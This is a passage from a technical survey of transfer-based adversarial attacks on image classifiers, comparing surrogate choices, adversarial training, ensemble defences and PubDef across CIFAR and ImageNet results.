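Lowering the learning rate of a single model from 0.1 to 0.001 raised its robust accuracy under the transfer attack from 0% to 31% and reduced its clean accuracy from 95% to 89%. At 0.0001, robust accuracy was 48% and clean accuracy was 83%. Over the same range, robust accuracy under Square, a query attack, fell from 26% to 13%. Zimmer and Karame expected this trade-off, since a jagged loss often leaves a harmful perturbation close to the image, where a query attack can find it.

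They then searched 100 combinations of learning rate, momentum, batch size and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, for a compromise between the two attacks. The paper gives the results for JPEG compression and adversarial training as differences from the tuned model, which convert as follows:

| Single ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | Under transfer attack | Under Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default learning rate | 95% | 0% | 26% |
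| Tuned settings | 87% | 51% | 30% |
| JPEG compression | 85% | 35% | 30% |
| Adversarial training | 86% | 69% | 68% |

For the single model, tuning defends against transfer attacks better than JPEG compression does. Adversarial training has almost the same clean accuracy as tuning and is far more robust to both attacks, so tuning's remaining advantage is that it takes less compute. The tuned models trained for an average of 41 passes through the data instead of 186, while adversarial training can take up to 40 GPU-hours per model. This comparison excludes the search for the tuned settings, which trained 100 configurations.

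Splitting the training data among several models and averaging their logits narrowed the gap. With five models and a random split, the tuned ensemble kept 87% accuracy on clean inputs and reached 62% under transfer attacks and 44% under the Square attack. JPEG compression did about as well against the two attacks, with 63% and 42%. The paper's largest reported gain, 64 percentage points, also comes from this kind of ensemble. With three models, it reached 66% at a learning rate of 0.001, compared with 2% at the highest rates tested.

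The effect was much smaller on ImageNet, where lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.002 raised robust accuracy under transfer from 11% to 21% but cut clean accuracy from 69% to 56%. Few services would accept that trade-off. All the surrogates used default settings, and the study didn't test whether an attacker could restore the attack by training some with a low learning rate. An attacker limited to public models might have trouble finding such surrogates, so the method could still make attacks harder.

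### Gradient masking

A defence can also make a model look robust by making its gradients useless to an attacker. Suppose someone multiplies all the logits of a standard classifier by 1,000. The highest logit stays highest, so the predictions don't change. But a lead of 0.5 for the correct label becomes 500, so the computer rounds that label's probability to exactly 1 and the gradient of the loss becomes zero. FGSM then leaves the image unchanged and fails, while an attack crafted on an ordinary copy of the classifier works as well as before. This is called gradient masking. Harmful perturbations still exist within the budget, but the model's own gradient doesn't lead to them.

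Adversarial training can cause masking if the attack used in training is weak. A network trained only against one-step FGSM can lower its training loss by bending the loss surface near each image so that the single step goes the wrong way. The early digit experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues fits this pattern, since transferred FGSM examples fooled the trained network slightly more often than direct ones. According to Djilani and colleagues, Papernot's group found that training with small perturbations led to masking, which their transfer attack overcame by doubling the perturbation budget, whereas training with larger perturbations gave real robustness. Multi-step PGD makes masking harder because the attack recalculates the gradient as it moves, and ensemble adversarial training, covered later, adds attacks from other models.

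Comparing transferred and white-box attacks at the same budget helps show what kind of protection a model has. If transferred attacks succeed more often, harmful perturbations exist that the white-box attack fails to find, usually because of gradient masking. If white-box attacks succeed far more often, the model's resistance to transfer comes at least partly from its mismatch with the surrogate, and a closer surrogate may remove that protection. If both fail, the evidence for robustness is stronger, especially if a gradient-free attack such as Square also fails.

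The robust ResNet-50 on ImageNet shows no sign of gradient masking. AutoAttack, which uses the model's own gradients, succeeds on 44% of images, compared with 16% for Square and at most 3% for LGV. The model withstands AutoAttack on the other 56%, and its mismatch with standard surrogates protects it from LGV on most of the images where AutoAttack succeeds.

Zimmer and Karame report no white-box test of their tuned models, but the tuned single model's robust accuracy is 30% under Square, compared with 51% under transfer. An attacker who has the weights can also run Square, so the model's robust accuracy against the best white-box attack is at most 30%. At least 21 percentage points of its resistance to transfer therefore come from its differences from the surrogates. Adversarial training shows no such gap, with 69% and 68% on the same two tests, though a white-box attack would probably bring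 its accuracy below both figures.

### The cost in clean accuracy and training time

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy from 95% to 86%, so the model made almost three times as many mistakes on ordinary images. For ImageNet, RobustBlack reports that its robust ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 35.0% under AutoAttack, and that the attack succeeds on 43.8% of images. If that success rate covers only images the model first classified correctly, its clean accuracy can be estimated at 0.350/0.562, or about 62%. The ordinary ResNet-50 in the experiments by Guo, Rana and colleagues reached about 76%.

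Whether adversarial training is worth the lost accuracy on clean images depends on how many inputs are attacks. Under LGV at 4/255, about 7.5% of the standard model's answers would still be correct, compared with about 60% of the robust model's. The robust model gives more correct answers overall only if attackers tamper with more than about one image in five, and few services are attacked that often. But a mistake caused by an attacker may do more harm than an ordinary one, for example when a filter lets through an image it was meant to block. If each such mistake does 100 times as much harm, the robust model is the better choice once about one image in 390 is an attack.

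The trade-off is smaller for larger models. The same estimate puts the robust Swin-L's clean accuracy at about 80%, higher than that of the standard ResNet-50. Djilani and colleagues argue that large models with extensive augmentation can now become robust without losing clean accuracy. This seems overstated for Swin-L, whose standard version reaches about 86%. Still, a service that runs an ordinary ResNet-50 could gain both accuracy and robustness by switching to the robust Swin-L, provided it can run a model with nearly eight times as many parameters. It may not have to do the adversarial training itself, since the robust models in these experiments are public, but an attacker could then download the same weights, so the target would no longer be secret.

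## Attacks from surrogates that are themselves adversarially trained

Against an adversarially trained target, the stronger transfer attacks do several times more damage when the attacker's surrogate is also adversarially trained. Against a standard target, adversarially trained surrogates did badly in one large study and very well in two others. Most of that disagreement comes from differences in the perturbation budget and in how strongly the surrogate was trained.

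### Matching the surrogate to the target

In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) ran nine attacks on 181 image classifiers, using 18 as surrogates and the rest as targets. The perturbation budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Their robust models came from RobustBench, and most had some form of adversarial training. For each dataset they chose three robust surrogates, those with the lowest, median and highest accuracy under white-box AutoAttack.

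They report each target's total error under attack. The table shows how many percentage points the attack added to the error on clean images, averaged over all targets of each kind. VNI-FGSM is closely related to VMI-FGSM, the attack that averages gradients over neighbouring images.

| Targets | Nine attacks, standard surrogate | Nine attacks, median robust surrogate | VNI-FGSM, standard surrogate | VNI-FGSM, median robust surrogate |
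|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust | 2.54 | 9.00 | 3.40 | 17.19 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 71.43 | 20.85 | 79.57 | 23.84 |
| ImageNet, robust | 1.70 | 4.22 | 1.67 | 8.07 |
| ImageNet, standard | 33.21 | 8.16 | 33.94 | 10.62 |

The attacker does best when the surrogate's training matches the target's. On both datasets, VNI-FGSM adds about five times as much error to robust targets with a robust surrogate as with a standard one. BIA and SSAH, two of the weakest attacks, are exceptions and do slightly better against robust ImageNet targets with standard surrogates.

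On CIFAR-10, the LGV attack built on the median robust surrogate added 85.91 points of error to standard targets, while no other attack built on that surrogate added more than 23.84. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that LGV's extra training at a high learning rate undoes the surrogate's robustness.

They also tested whether more robust surrogates transfer better to robust targets. They ranked 68 robust CIFAR-10 models by accuracy under AutoAttack, picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used each to attack all the other robust models. For every attack, the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and the attack's success was between −0.5 and 0.5, and they concluded that robustness matters little. But with only ten surrogates, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship. All ten surrogates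 also came from a robustness leaderboard, which leaves out models that are only slightly robust.

### The value of hiding a defence

Since the best surrogate depends on the target, an attacker gains something by knowing whether the target is robust. Fenaux and colleagues treat this as a game in which the defender picks a standard or robust target and the attacker picks a standard or robust surrogate. The attacker wants the target's total error to be high and the defender wants it low. For VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the errors are:

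| | Standard target | Robust target |
|---|---|---|
| Standard surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Robust surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender always uses a robust target, the attacker uses a robust surrogate and gets 36.41%. The defender could then lower the error to 34.84% by switching to a standard target, but the attacker would respond with a standard surrogate and get 58.16%. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so each side does best by choosing at random. Let q be the probability that the defender uses the standard target. The defender sets q so that both surrogates work equally well:

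58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

This gives q = 0.215 and an expected error of 36.07%. By the same calculation, the attacker should use a standard surrogate 5.3% of the time. If the defender has to announce its choice, the robust target is the better option, with an error of 36.41%. Disclosure therefore raises the error by 0.34 percentage points, or about one extra mistake in every 300 attacked images.

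For the same attack on CIFAR-10, disclosure does not raise the error, because the robust target has the lower error against either surrogate. Across all nine attacks and both datasets, disclosure raised the error in 11 of 18 cases, by at most 1.04 points. When the attacker can choose the attack as well as the surrogate, disclosure raises the error by 0.18 points on ImageNet and has no effect on CIFAR-10.

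The secret mixture's 0.34-point advantage comes mostly from the standard model's higher clean accuracy. The standard ImageNet targets misclassify 24.22% of clean images, and the robust ones misclassify 28.34%. If those errors are excluded, the robust target does better against both surrogates, so the defender would have no reason to randomise.

However, the game assumes an attacker who already plays well and uses a robust surrogate about 95% of the time even without disclosure. An attacker who uses standard surrogates out of habit, as most published evaluations do, would gain more from disclosure. Switching to a robust surrogate would raise the error of a robust ImageNet target from 30.01% to 36.41%, and that of a robust CIFAR-10 target from 15.68% to 29.47%. Secrecy could therefore keep the error several points lower against a careless attacker, until that attacker thinks of trying both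 surrogates. The game also doesn't let the attacker combine a standard and a robust surrogate in one attack, though doing so might remove the need to choose between them.

### Lightly trained models at a larger budget

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, adversarially trained 36 ImageNet architectures and compared them with their standard versions. They used a perturbation budget of only 2/255 and free adversarial training, which takes less computation because it updates the perturbation and the weights from the same gradient calculation.

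The transfer tests raised the attack budget to 16/255, eight times the budget used to train the robust models. The attack, MIG, averages gradients over 20 versions of the image, ranging from nearly black to full brightness, and adds momentum. The tests used 2,000 photographs, with four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in a standard and a robust version. The table shows the targets' accuracy, and its clean figures are averages of the accuracies reported for the individual models.

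| | Clean images | Attacks from standard surrogates | Attacks from robust surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard targets | 78.3% | 32.88% | 26.58% |
| Robust targets | 64.3% | 48.09% | 13.16% |

The robust targets have clean accuracies of 57.15% to 68.15%, so much of the error behind the 48.09% figure was present before the attack. Attacks from standard surrogates lower these targets' accuracy by about 16 points, compared with about 51 points for attacks from robust surrogates.

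Awad and colleagues also say that robust surrogates work better against robust targets than against standard ones, since they leave robust targets with 13.16% accuracy and standard targets with 26.58%. Robust targets lost about as many percentage points as standard ones (51.2 and 51.7), but they started from a lower accuracy, so they lost 80% of it while the standard targets lost 66% of theirs.

The better surrogate also depended on the target's architecture. Against a standard DenseNet-201, a larger model from the same family, a standard DenseNet-121 cut accuracy to 8.45% and a robust one cut it to 11.95%. Against a standard vision transformer, which has a very different design, the robust DenseNet-121 was much more effective, leaving 34.60% accuracy compared with 53.05%. Sharing an architecture family hardly helped the standard DenseNet-121 against a robust DenseNet-201, which kept 46.60%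 accuracy, compared with 6.85% when the robust DenseNet-121 was the surrogate.

Awad and colleagues think that robust models rely on shared features that people would recognise, so a perturbation that disrupts those features in one model disrupts them in the others. They illustrate this with maps of the pixels that most influence a prediction. For a photograph of an ostrich, the robust DenseNet-121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the standard one relied on feather texture and patches of background. A few maps like this make the idea plausible but don't test it.

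The targets in this experiment were not very robust. The experiment's adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept 13.21% accuracy under white-box PGD at 4/255. The robust ResNet-50 that Djilani and colleagues tested kept 35.0% at the same budget under AutoAttack, a stronger attack. The fall to 13.16% therefore doesn't show that a target trained at 4/255 or 8/255 would do as badly.

### Input diversity weakens robust surrogates

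*The Scissors Effect* compares a standard ResNet-50 with one adversarially trained at 4/255 as surrogates for attacking four standard ImageNet models with other architectures. The attacks used MI-FGSM at a budget of 16/255, with or without input diversity (random resizing and padding at each step). Any wrong answer counted as a success.

With input diversity, the average success rate rose from 44.0% to 58.6% for the standard surrogate but fell from 76.0% to 65.7% for the robust one. The robust surrogate still did better, but its lead shrank from 32 percentage points to 7. The same pattern appeared when the researchers added input diversity to ten different attacks, although against the main target only four of the ten changes for each surrogate were large enough to rule out chance.

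The direction of the effect was much more stable than the success rates. MI-FGSM attacks built on the robust ResNet-50 succeeded against a Swin-B model on 68.6% of images with one software library and 42.2% with another. The libraries differ in default step size, number of steps and image preprocessing.

The paper also proposes a reason why input diversity helps attacks from standard surrogates but weakens attacks from robust ones. According to this explanation, averaging over resized images removes noise from the gradient but also biases it. A standard surrogate has a noisy gradient and gains overall, while a robust one has little noise to remove and is affected only by the bias. Measurements on 15 surrogates mostly fit this account, but a ResNet-50 trained at 8/255 had a noisy gradient and still lost 6.6 points from input diversity. The researchers also proved that such a reversal can occur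 in a simplified model where resizing acts on the gradient as a fixed linear operation. On real networks, the error of that approximation was larger than the gradient itself, so they consider the explanation only a candidate.

The other unproven claim is a practical rule: turn input diversity off if small random changes to the image hardly alter the direction of the surrogate's gradient. The rule correctly predicted whether input diversity would help or hurt for all seven ImageNet surrogates held back for testing, but for only three of seven on CIFAR-100, where input diversity made almost no difference. Over 27 cases it was right 21 times, as often as a rule based only on whether the surrogate was adversarially trained. The researchers claim their main finding only for surrogates trained against per-pixel perturbations.

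### Why the results for standard targets differ

Fenaux and colleagues found that robust surrogates produce weak attacks against standard targets, while the other two studies found that they produce strong ones on ImageNet. Comparing the studies side by side resolves much of this disagreement. The last two columns show the standard targets' error rates, which include mistakes the targets make without any attack. The training budget listed for Fenaux and colleagues is the one RobustBench uses for that dataset, and most of its models were trained at that budget.

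| Study and attack | Dataset | Attack budget | Robust surrogate's training budget | Error from standard surrogate | Error from robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenaux and colleagues, VNI-FGSM | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 8/255 | 85.6% | 29.8% |
| *The Scissors Effect*, MI-FGSM | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 8/255 | 83.9% | 29.1% |
| Fenaux and colleagues, VNI-FGSM | ImageNet | 4/255 | 4/255 | 58.2% | 34.8% |
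| *The Scissors Effect*, MI-FGSM | ImageNet | 4/255 | 4/255 | 32.5% | 34.9% |
| *The Scissors Effect*, MI-FGSM | ImageNet | 16/255 | 4/255 | 44.0% | 76.0% |
| Awad and colleagues, MIG | ImageNet | 16/255 | 2/255 | 67.1% | 73.4% |

The two studies agree on CIFAR-10, where their figures are nearly the same. On ImageNet, the robust surrogate's 32-point lead at 16/255 shrinks to about 2 points at 4/255, the budget that Fenaux and colleagues used. Adding input diversity at that budget raises the standard surrogate to 47.1%, well ahead of the robust one.

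The strength of the surrogate's training matters as much as the attack budget. *The Scissors Effect* includes a comparison of ResNet-50 surrogates that differ only in their training budget, all attacking a standard Swin-B at 16/255:

| Surrogate's training budget | MI-FGSM | With input diversity |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 41.2% | 54.2% |
| 0.5/255 | 88.4% | 82.9% |
| 1/255 | 86.0% | 79.1% |
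| 2/255 | 78.4% | 65.9% |
| 4/255 | 62.2% | 51.3% |
| 8/255 | 44.4% | 37.8% |

The surrogate with the least adversarial training transfers best, and by 8/255 the advantage over a standard surrogate is nearly gone. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) reported a similar result earlier, using targeted attacks, which are harder to transfer, and surrogates trained against perturbations of limited ℓ2 norm. At an attack budget of 16/255, attacks built on a standard ResNet-50 made a standard VGG-16 give the chosen label on 40.0% of images, compared with 78.8% for a surrogate trained at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 and 62.4% for one trained at 1. A perturbation of norm 0.1 spread evenly over an image changes each pixel value by less than 0.07/255, so very little robustness was enough to improve transfer.

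The best amount of adversarial training for the surrogate depends on the target. Against CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, attack success rose from 0.4% with the standard surrogate to 11.2% with the surrogate trained at 0.1 and 26.7% with the one trained at 1. When the target was itself adversarially trained, attacks from the standard surrogate did not transfer, and success increased substantially with the surrogate's robustness.

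Springer and colleagues explain the peak by the features that the surrogate and target share. A standard surrogate relies partly on features that few other models use. A little adversarial training removes those, but a lot also removes non-robust features that standard targets depend on, so the attack doesn't alter them. To test this, they altered one image until its representation in the surrogate's last internal layer resembled that of a second image, then measured how similar the two images' representations were in the target's last internal layer. For VGG-16 on ImageNet, the cosine similarity was 0.33 with a standard surrogate, 0.53 with one trained at 0.1, and 0.33 again with one trained at 5.

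On CIFAR-10, the same test gave 0.74 with a standard surrogate, at most 0.75 with a slightly robust one, and 0.64 with one trained at 1. Slight robustness helps less there, and the peak comes at a lower level of robustness. The heavily trained CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench are probably well past that peak, which would explain why they are poor surrogates for standard targets.

The effect of the surrogate's training budget may also depend on the attack budget. In the studies above, robust surrogates clearly beat standard ones on ImageNet when the attack budget was at least four times the surrogate's training budget, and did worse or about the same when the two were equal. A model trained at 4/255 resists many perturbations of that size, so an attacker limited to 4/255 often can't fool the surrogate. An attacker allowed 16/255 has room to find a perturbation that fools the surrogate and transfers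 to the target. No study here varied both budgets systematically, so this is only a pattern in a handful of results.

At 4/255 on ImageNet, Fenaux and colleagues' standard surrogates did much better than the one in *The Scissors Effect*. Their attack was stronger, and the choice of targets may also have contributed to the gap. They attacked 68 standard models from a general PyTorch collection, some of them probably related to the surrogates, while *The Scissors Effect* deliberately chose targets from different families. Awad and colleagues' DenseNet results suggest that related targets favour standard surrogates.

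### How the surrogate changes a defence's score

A defender who tests a robust model only with standard surrogates will overestimate its protection. In Fenaux and colleagues' tests on robust targets, the best attack from a standard surrogate added 4.61 points of error on CIFAR-10 and 3.67 on ImageNet. The best attacks from robust surrogates added 17.19 and 8.15.

Adversarial training still works fairly well at these budgets. The robust ImageNet targets classify 71.66% of clean images correctly, so a loss of 8.15 points is about 11% of their correct answers. In Djilani and colleagues' tests at the same budget, white-box AutoAttack succeeded on 26% to 44% of images, depending on the robust model. A robust surrogate closes part of the gap between transfer and white-box attacks, but keeping the weights secret still provides most of its benefit.

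At 16/255, the choice of surrogate can determine whether a defence appears to help or harm. In the experiments by Awad and colleagues, robust targets were 15 points more accurate than standard ones under attacks from standard surrogates, but 13 points less accurate under attacks from robust surrogates. If the attacker picks the most damaging of the eight surrogates for each target, the standard targets average 18.3% accuracy and the robust ones 7.1%. Light adversarial training therefore left these models worse off against MIG at a budget far beyond the one they trained for. They may not be worse off against every attack, because OPS leaves undefended models with less than 10% accuracy at the same budget.

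*The Scissors Effect* warns that input diversity can also inflate a defence's score by weakening attacks from robust surrogates. Its evidence comes mainly from standard targets. On CIFAR-10, input diversity weakened attacks from one robust surrogate by 6.8 points against a standard VGG-16 but made almost no difference (+0.1 points) against an adversarially trained target. The warning is well supported for defences placed in front of a standard classifier, if those behave like the classifier itself, but not yet for adversarial training. Testing a particular model with input diversity on and off would show whether it inflates that model's score, and requires no additional surrogates.

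## Training against the surrogates an attacker is likely to use

If a transfer attack's success depends largely on the surrogate, a defender can craft attacks on the surrogates that attackers will probably choose and train the target on those. This reduces clean accuracy much less than ordinary adversarial training does, because the target has to withstand only certain perturbations instead of every perturbation within the budget. However, the target may not be protected against surrogates or attack methods that the defender left out.

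### Ensemble adversarial training

Attempts to use multi-step adversarial training on ImageNet had not succeeded by 2017, so researchers trained their networks on one-step attacks. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found that this produced gradient masking. They trained an Inception-v3 network on Step-LL, a version of FGSM that pushes the image towards the network's least likely label. The network's error rate was 26.6% under Step-LL attacks built on the network itself, 36.3% under those built on Inception-v4, and 64.8% when the attacker took a small random step before calculating the network's own gradient.

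Ensemble adversarial training is meant to prevent this by crafting some of the attacks on other networks with fixed weights. The network in training can't influence these attacks, so it can lower its loss on them only by classifying the attacked images correctly.

For each training batch, the method randomly picks either the network in training or one of the fixed networks, and replaces half the images in the batch with Step-LL attacks built on that network. The defender can compute the attacks from the fixed networks in advance, so most batches take less compute than in ordinary adversarial training.

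To test the method, Tramèr and colleagues used three networks that had played no part in the training. They ran five attacks on each of them and on an ensemble of all three, which gave 20 transfer attacks. The budget was 16/256, and any wrong answer counted as an error:

| Network and source of its training attacks | Clean error | White-box Step-LL | Worst of 20 transfer attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
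| Inception-v3, no attacks | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception-v3, itself | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception-v3, itself and two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception-v3, itself and three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, no attacks | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, itself | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, itself and two fixed networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

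For Inception-ResNet-v2, the worst transfer attack added about 7 points to the clean error after ensemble adversarial training, compared with about 25 points for the standard network. The training lowered clean accuracy by only 0.6 points. Adding a third fixed network to Inception-v3's training made little difference to its robustness against transfer attacks, so Tramèr and colleagues attributed most of the benefit to separating the attacks from the network being trained, rather than to the variety of sources. The networks remained vulnerable to stronger white-box attacks, including the attack with a random first step.

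The Inception-ResNet-v2 network came first among 70 entries in the opening round of the NIPS 2017 defence contest, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. Its developers then published the weights, and in the final round the network alone scored 77.3%. Some of the later attacks used the published weights, and others may just have been better. Many of the final entries still built on this network. One of them randomly changed each image before passing it to the network, and kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every attack submitted. HGD, the denoiser that won on average accuracy, fell to 11.8% against the attack that worked best on it.

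### Newer attacks on the same networks

The strongest transfer attack in the 2017 tests was one-step FGSM, because the multi-step attacks of the time transferred poorly. Attackers now have much better methods. Liu and colleagues tested FRO, their 2026 attack that stretches and tilts the image, on the three networks trained on attacks from fixed sources. With a single Inception-v3 surrogate and ε = 16/255, it succeeded on 96.2% of images against the Inception-v3 trained with two fixed networks, 93.3% against the one trained with three, and 89.7% against the Inception-ResNet-v2.

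Errors on clean images can't explain success rates this high. If the Inception-ResNet-v2 had the clean error measured in 2017 and FRO corrected none of its mistakes, the attack still changed about 87% of the model's correct answers to wrong ones. Even DeCoWA, the weakest of the five rival attacks in the same test, succeeded on 76.1% to 85.5% of images, so the result doesn't depend on one unusually strong attack.

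All three networks had trained on attacks from a fixed Inception-v3, the same architecture that Liu and colleagues used as their surrogate, though the weights may have differed. The change in attack method therefore seems to have mattered more than any change in surrogate. Tramèr and colleagues had proved a bound on the error from future transfer attacks, but only for attacks that are not "much stronger", on average, than those used in training. FRO calculates 21 gradients at each of its ten steps, while Step-LL calculates one in total.

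Multi-step adversarial training resisted attack far better in the same experiment. FRO succeeded on 43.0% of images against a network trained this way. Many of those may be images the network misclassifies even without an attack, since the weakest attack also reached 37.8%. The defender still has to weigh that protection against the loss of accuracy on clean images.

### Making the members of an ensemble fail on different inputs

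A defender can also run several networks together and train them to make different mistakes. Suppose three networks vote on each image, and an attack fools each of them 30% of the time. The vote is wrong 30% of the time if the attack fools all three on the same images, 21.6% of the time if their failures are independent, and never if no image fools more than one network.

DVERGE, which Huanrui Yang and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains each member of an ensemble on attacks built on the other members. It alters an image until one member's internal features resemble those of a different image. The other members then learn to give the altered image its original label, so they rely on features that the same perturbation doesn't disturb.

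TRS, which Zhuolin Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, works on the gradients directly. In simplified form, it minimises

Σ L(fᵢ(x), y) + a · Σ cos(gᵢ, gⱼ) + b · Σ ‖gᵢ‖

Here gᵢ is the gradient of member i's loss with respect to the image, and a and b set the strength of the two penalties. The middle sum covers every pair of members. The penalties lower gradient alignment and gradient size, which together largely determine how well an attack on one member transfers to another.

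But attackers who use a public surrogate don't start from a member of the ensemble. Even if two members have very different gradients, one member's gradients can closely match the surrogate's. Sitawarin and colleagues tried to correct this with a version called Frozen TRS, which trains a single target model and penalises similarity between its gradients and those of fixed public models.

They tested these defences on CIFAR-10 and scored each one by its accuracy under the most damaging transfer attack from public models:

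| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Under the worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| DVERGE | 88.6% | 33.4% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 87.6% | 59.6% |
| TRS | 90.7% | 30.1% |
| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9% | 66.7% |
| Frozen TRS | 86.1% | 49.9% |
| Best single adversarially trained model | 85.3% | 68.8% |

A single adversarially trained network beat every ensemble under attack, except on CIFAR-100, where TRS with adversarial training scored 39.1% and the single network 32.8%. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that both ensemble methods outperformed a single adversarially trained network in earlier tests. One possible reason for the reversal is that half of the public surrogates in their own test had some form of robust training.

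Frozen TRS outperformed plain TRS by almost 20 points, which suggests that differing from the attacker's surrogates matters more than differing from other ensemble members. Sitawarin and colleagues concluded that a gradient penalty is still an indirect way to achieve this, and that training on the transfer attacks themselves works better.

### PubDef and its game

PubDef trains the target model against attacks built on public models. It is designed for an attacker who relies on public models and known attack algorithms, and who can neither train a network nor query the target repeatedly. The default assumption is that the defender knows the same public models as the attacker.

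In *Defending Against Transfer Attacks From Public Models*, a web summary of their work, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) call this threat model weaker than the usual one for transfer attacks, in which attackers may train their own surrogates. They expect attacks under the weaker model to become the most common because they require the fewest resources. They rely on secrecy, query limits and monitoring against other attacks.

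These assumptions reduce the attacker's options to a finite list. With s surrogates and a algorithms, the attacker has s · a ways to craft an image. PubDef chooses the weights of the target f to minimise

average over (x, y) of [ L(f(x), y) + Σ πᵢ · L(f(x_adv,i), y) ]

Here x_adv,i is the image made with the i-th pair of surrogate and algorithm, and πᵢ is that pair's weight. The attacked images depend only on the public models, so the defender can make them before training starts, unlike in ordinary adversarial training.

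Sitawarin and colleagues treat the choice of πᵢ as a game in which the attacker picks a pair and the defender picks a target. The defender's payoff is the target's accuracy on the attacked images. In a simple version, the defender trains a separate target against each pair and picks one at random for each input. Suppose there are two pairs, and each target is 95% accurate against the pair it trained on and 50% against the other. If the defender picks each target half the time, the expected accuracy is 72.5% whichever pair the attacker uses.

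The researchers solved this game for four public models, with PGD as the only algorithm. When both sides used their best random strategies, accuracy was 73.0%. The researchers then trained one target against all four attacks with equal weights, and its accuracy against them was 96.3%, 90.4%, 94.6% and 96.0%. A single network can learn to resist several attacks at once, while switching between specialised targets can only average their strengths.

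There is no known efficient way to find the best strategies when the defender can choose any weights for the network. PubDef therefore picks one pair of surrogate model and attack at random for each training step. In most cases, this worked as well as or better than schemes that gave more weight to the most damaging attacks.

### Choosing the surrogates

Training against every public model would take a lot of compute, so PubDef trains against only a few. Sitawarin and colleagues found that how a surrogate was trained mattered more than its architecture. They sorted public models into four groups by training method: standard training, adversarial training with a limit on the change to each pixel, adversarial training with an ℓ2 limit on the whole change, and training to cope with corruptions such as blur or noise.

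The defender starts with one surrogate from each group, choosing the most robust model in each of the last three. After training the target, the defender attacks it from every public model. If another member of a group produces a stronger attack than the chosen surrogate, the defender swaps it in and trains again. CIFAR-10 needed no swaps, while CIFAR-100 and ImageNet needed one each. The researchers used only three groups for those two datasets because ℓ2-trained public models were hard to find.

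The selection makes a large difference. PubDef's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the worst of the 264 attacks was 88.6% with all four groups, and it changed as follows when one group was missing:

| Group left out of training | Accuracy under the worst attack |
|---|---|
| Standard | 83.4% |
| Per-pixel adversarial training | 80.6% |
| ℓ2 adversarial training | 60.1% |
| Corruption training | 56.9% |

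In each case, the most damaging attack came from the missing group. Picking four surrogates at random gave an average of 62.9%, while picking one at random from each group gave 77.3%. Training on all 24 public models instead of four raised accuracy under attack by only about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about as much. A defender therefore gains more from covering every kind of training than from adding more models of the same kind.

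### Results against 264 attacks

The 264 attacks for each dataset pair each of 24 public models with each of 11 algorithms. The target model was a WideResNet-34-10 for the two CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The adversarially trained baselines come from RobustBench, which uses perturbation limits of 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet. The attacks probably used the same limits.

| | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, worst attack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, worst attack | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, worst attack |
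|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.3% | 0.0% | 81.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Best adversarially trained model | 85.3% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 32.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 76.2% | 50.8% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

On CIFAR-10, PubDef keeps almost all of the undefended model's clean accuracy, and its accuracy under attack is 20 points higher than that of the best adversarially trained model. The adversarially trained model lost 16.5 points to the worst transfer attack. That loss is plausible, since Fenaux and colleagues' strongest attack from robust surrogates lowered the accuracy of robust CIFAR-10 models by an average of 17.2 points.

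The 27-point lead on ImageNet is less certain, because the baseline seems to be one of the 24 surrogates. The baseline is a ResNet-50 by Hadi Salman and colleagues, and the paper's list of surrogates includes a model with that description. Using that model to build an attack against itself would make the attack white-box. The paper defines the target as a model outside the public set, but doesn't say whether the baseline was excluded from the surrogates used to attack it.

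The baseline's accuracy of 36.2% looks like a white-box result. Djilani and colleagues reported 35.0% for a robust ResNet-50 under AutoAttack at 4/255, and Fenaux and colleagues' best transfer attack at that budget lowered the accuracy of robust ImageNet models by only about 8 points. A loss of 8 points would put the baseline at about 55% and cut PubDef's lead to about 8 points. Transfer attacks alone could still push the baseline below 55%, because the surrogates also include a closely related model from the same researchers. The CIFAR-100 baseline also appears to be among the surrogates, but the CIFAR-10 baseline does not. None of this affects PubDef's accuracy or its advantage on clean images.

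PubDef also takes fairly little time to train. Ordinary adversarial training takes N · T for N passes through the data, where T is the time for one pass. PubDef takes about 16T to prepare its attacks and another 0.2N · T to train. For 50 passes, that is about 26T, compared with 50T for ordinary adversarial training. A defender who trains several targets has to prepare the attacks only once.

### Unfamiliar surrogates and algorithms

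PubDef trained only on PGD attacks from three or four surrogates, so most of the 264 attacks were new to it. The table separates the effect of a new surrogate from that of a new algorithm, and again gives the accuracy under the worst attack of each kind:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate and algorithm both used in training | 90.3% | 70.6% |
| New surrogate, same algorithm | 90.3% | 68.6% |
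| Same surrogate, new algorithm | 90.3% | 63.0% |
| Both new | 88.6% | 63.0% |

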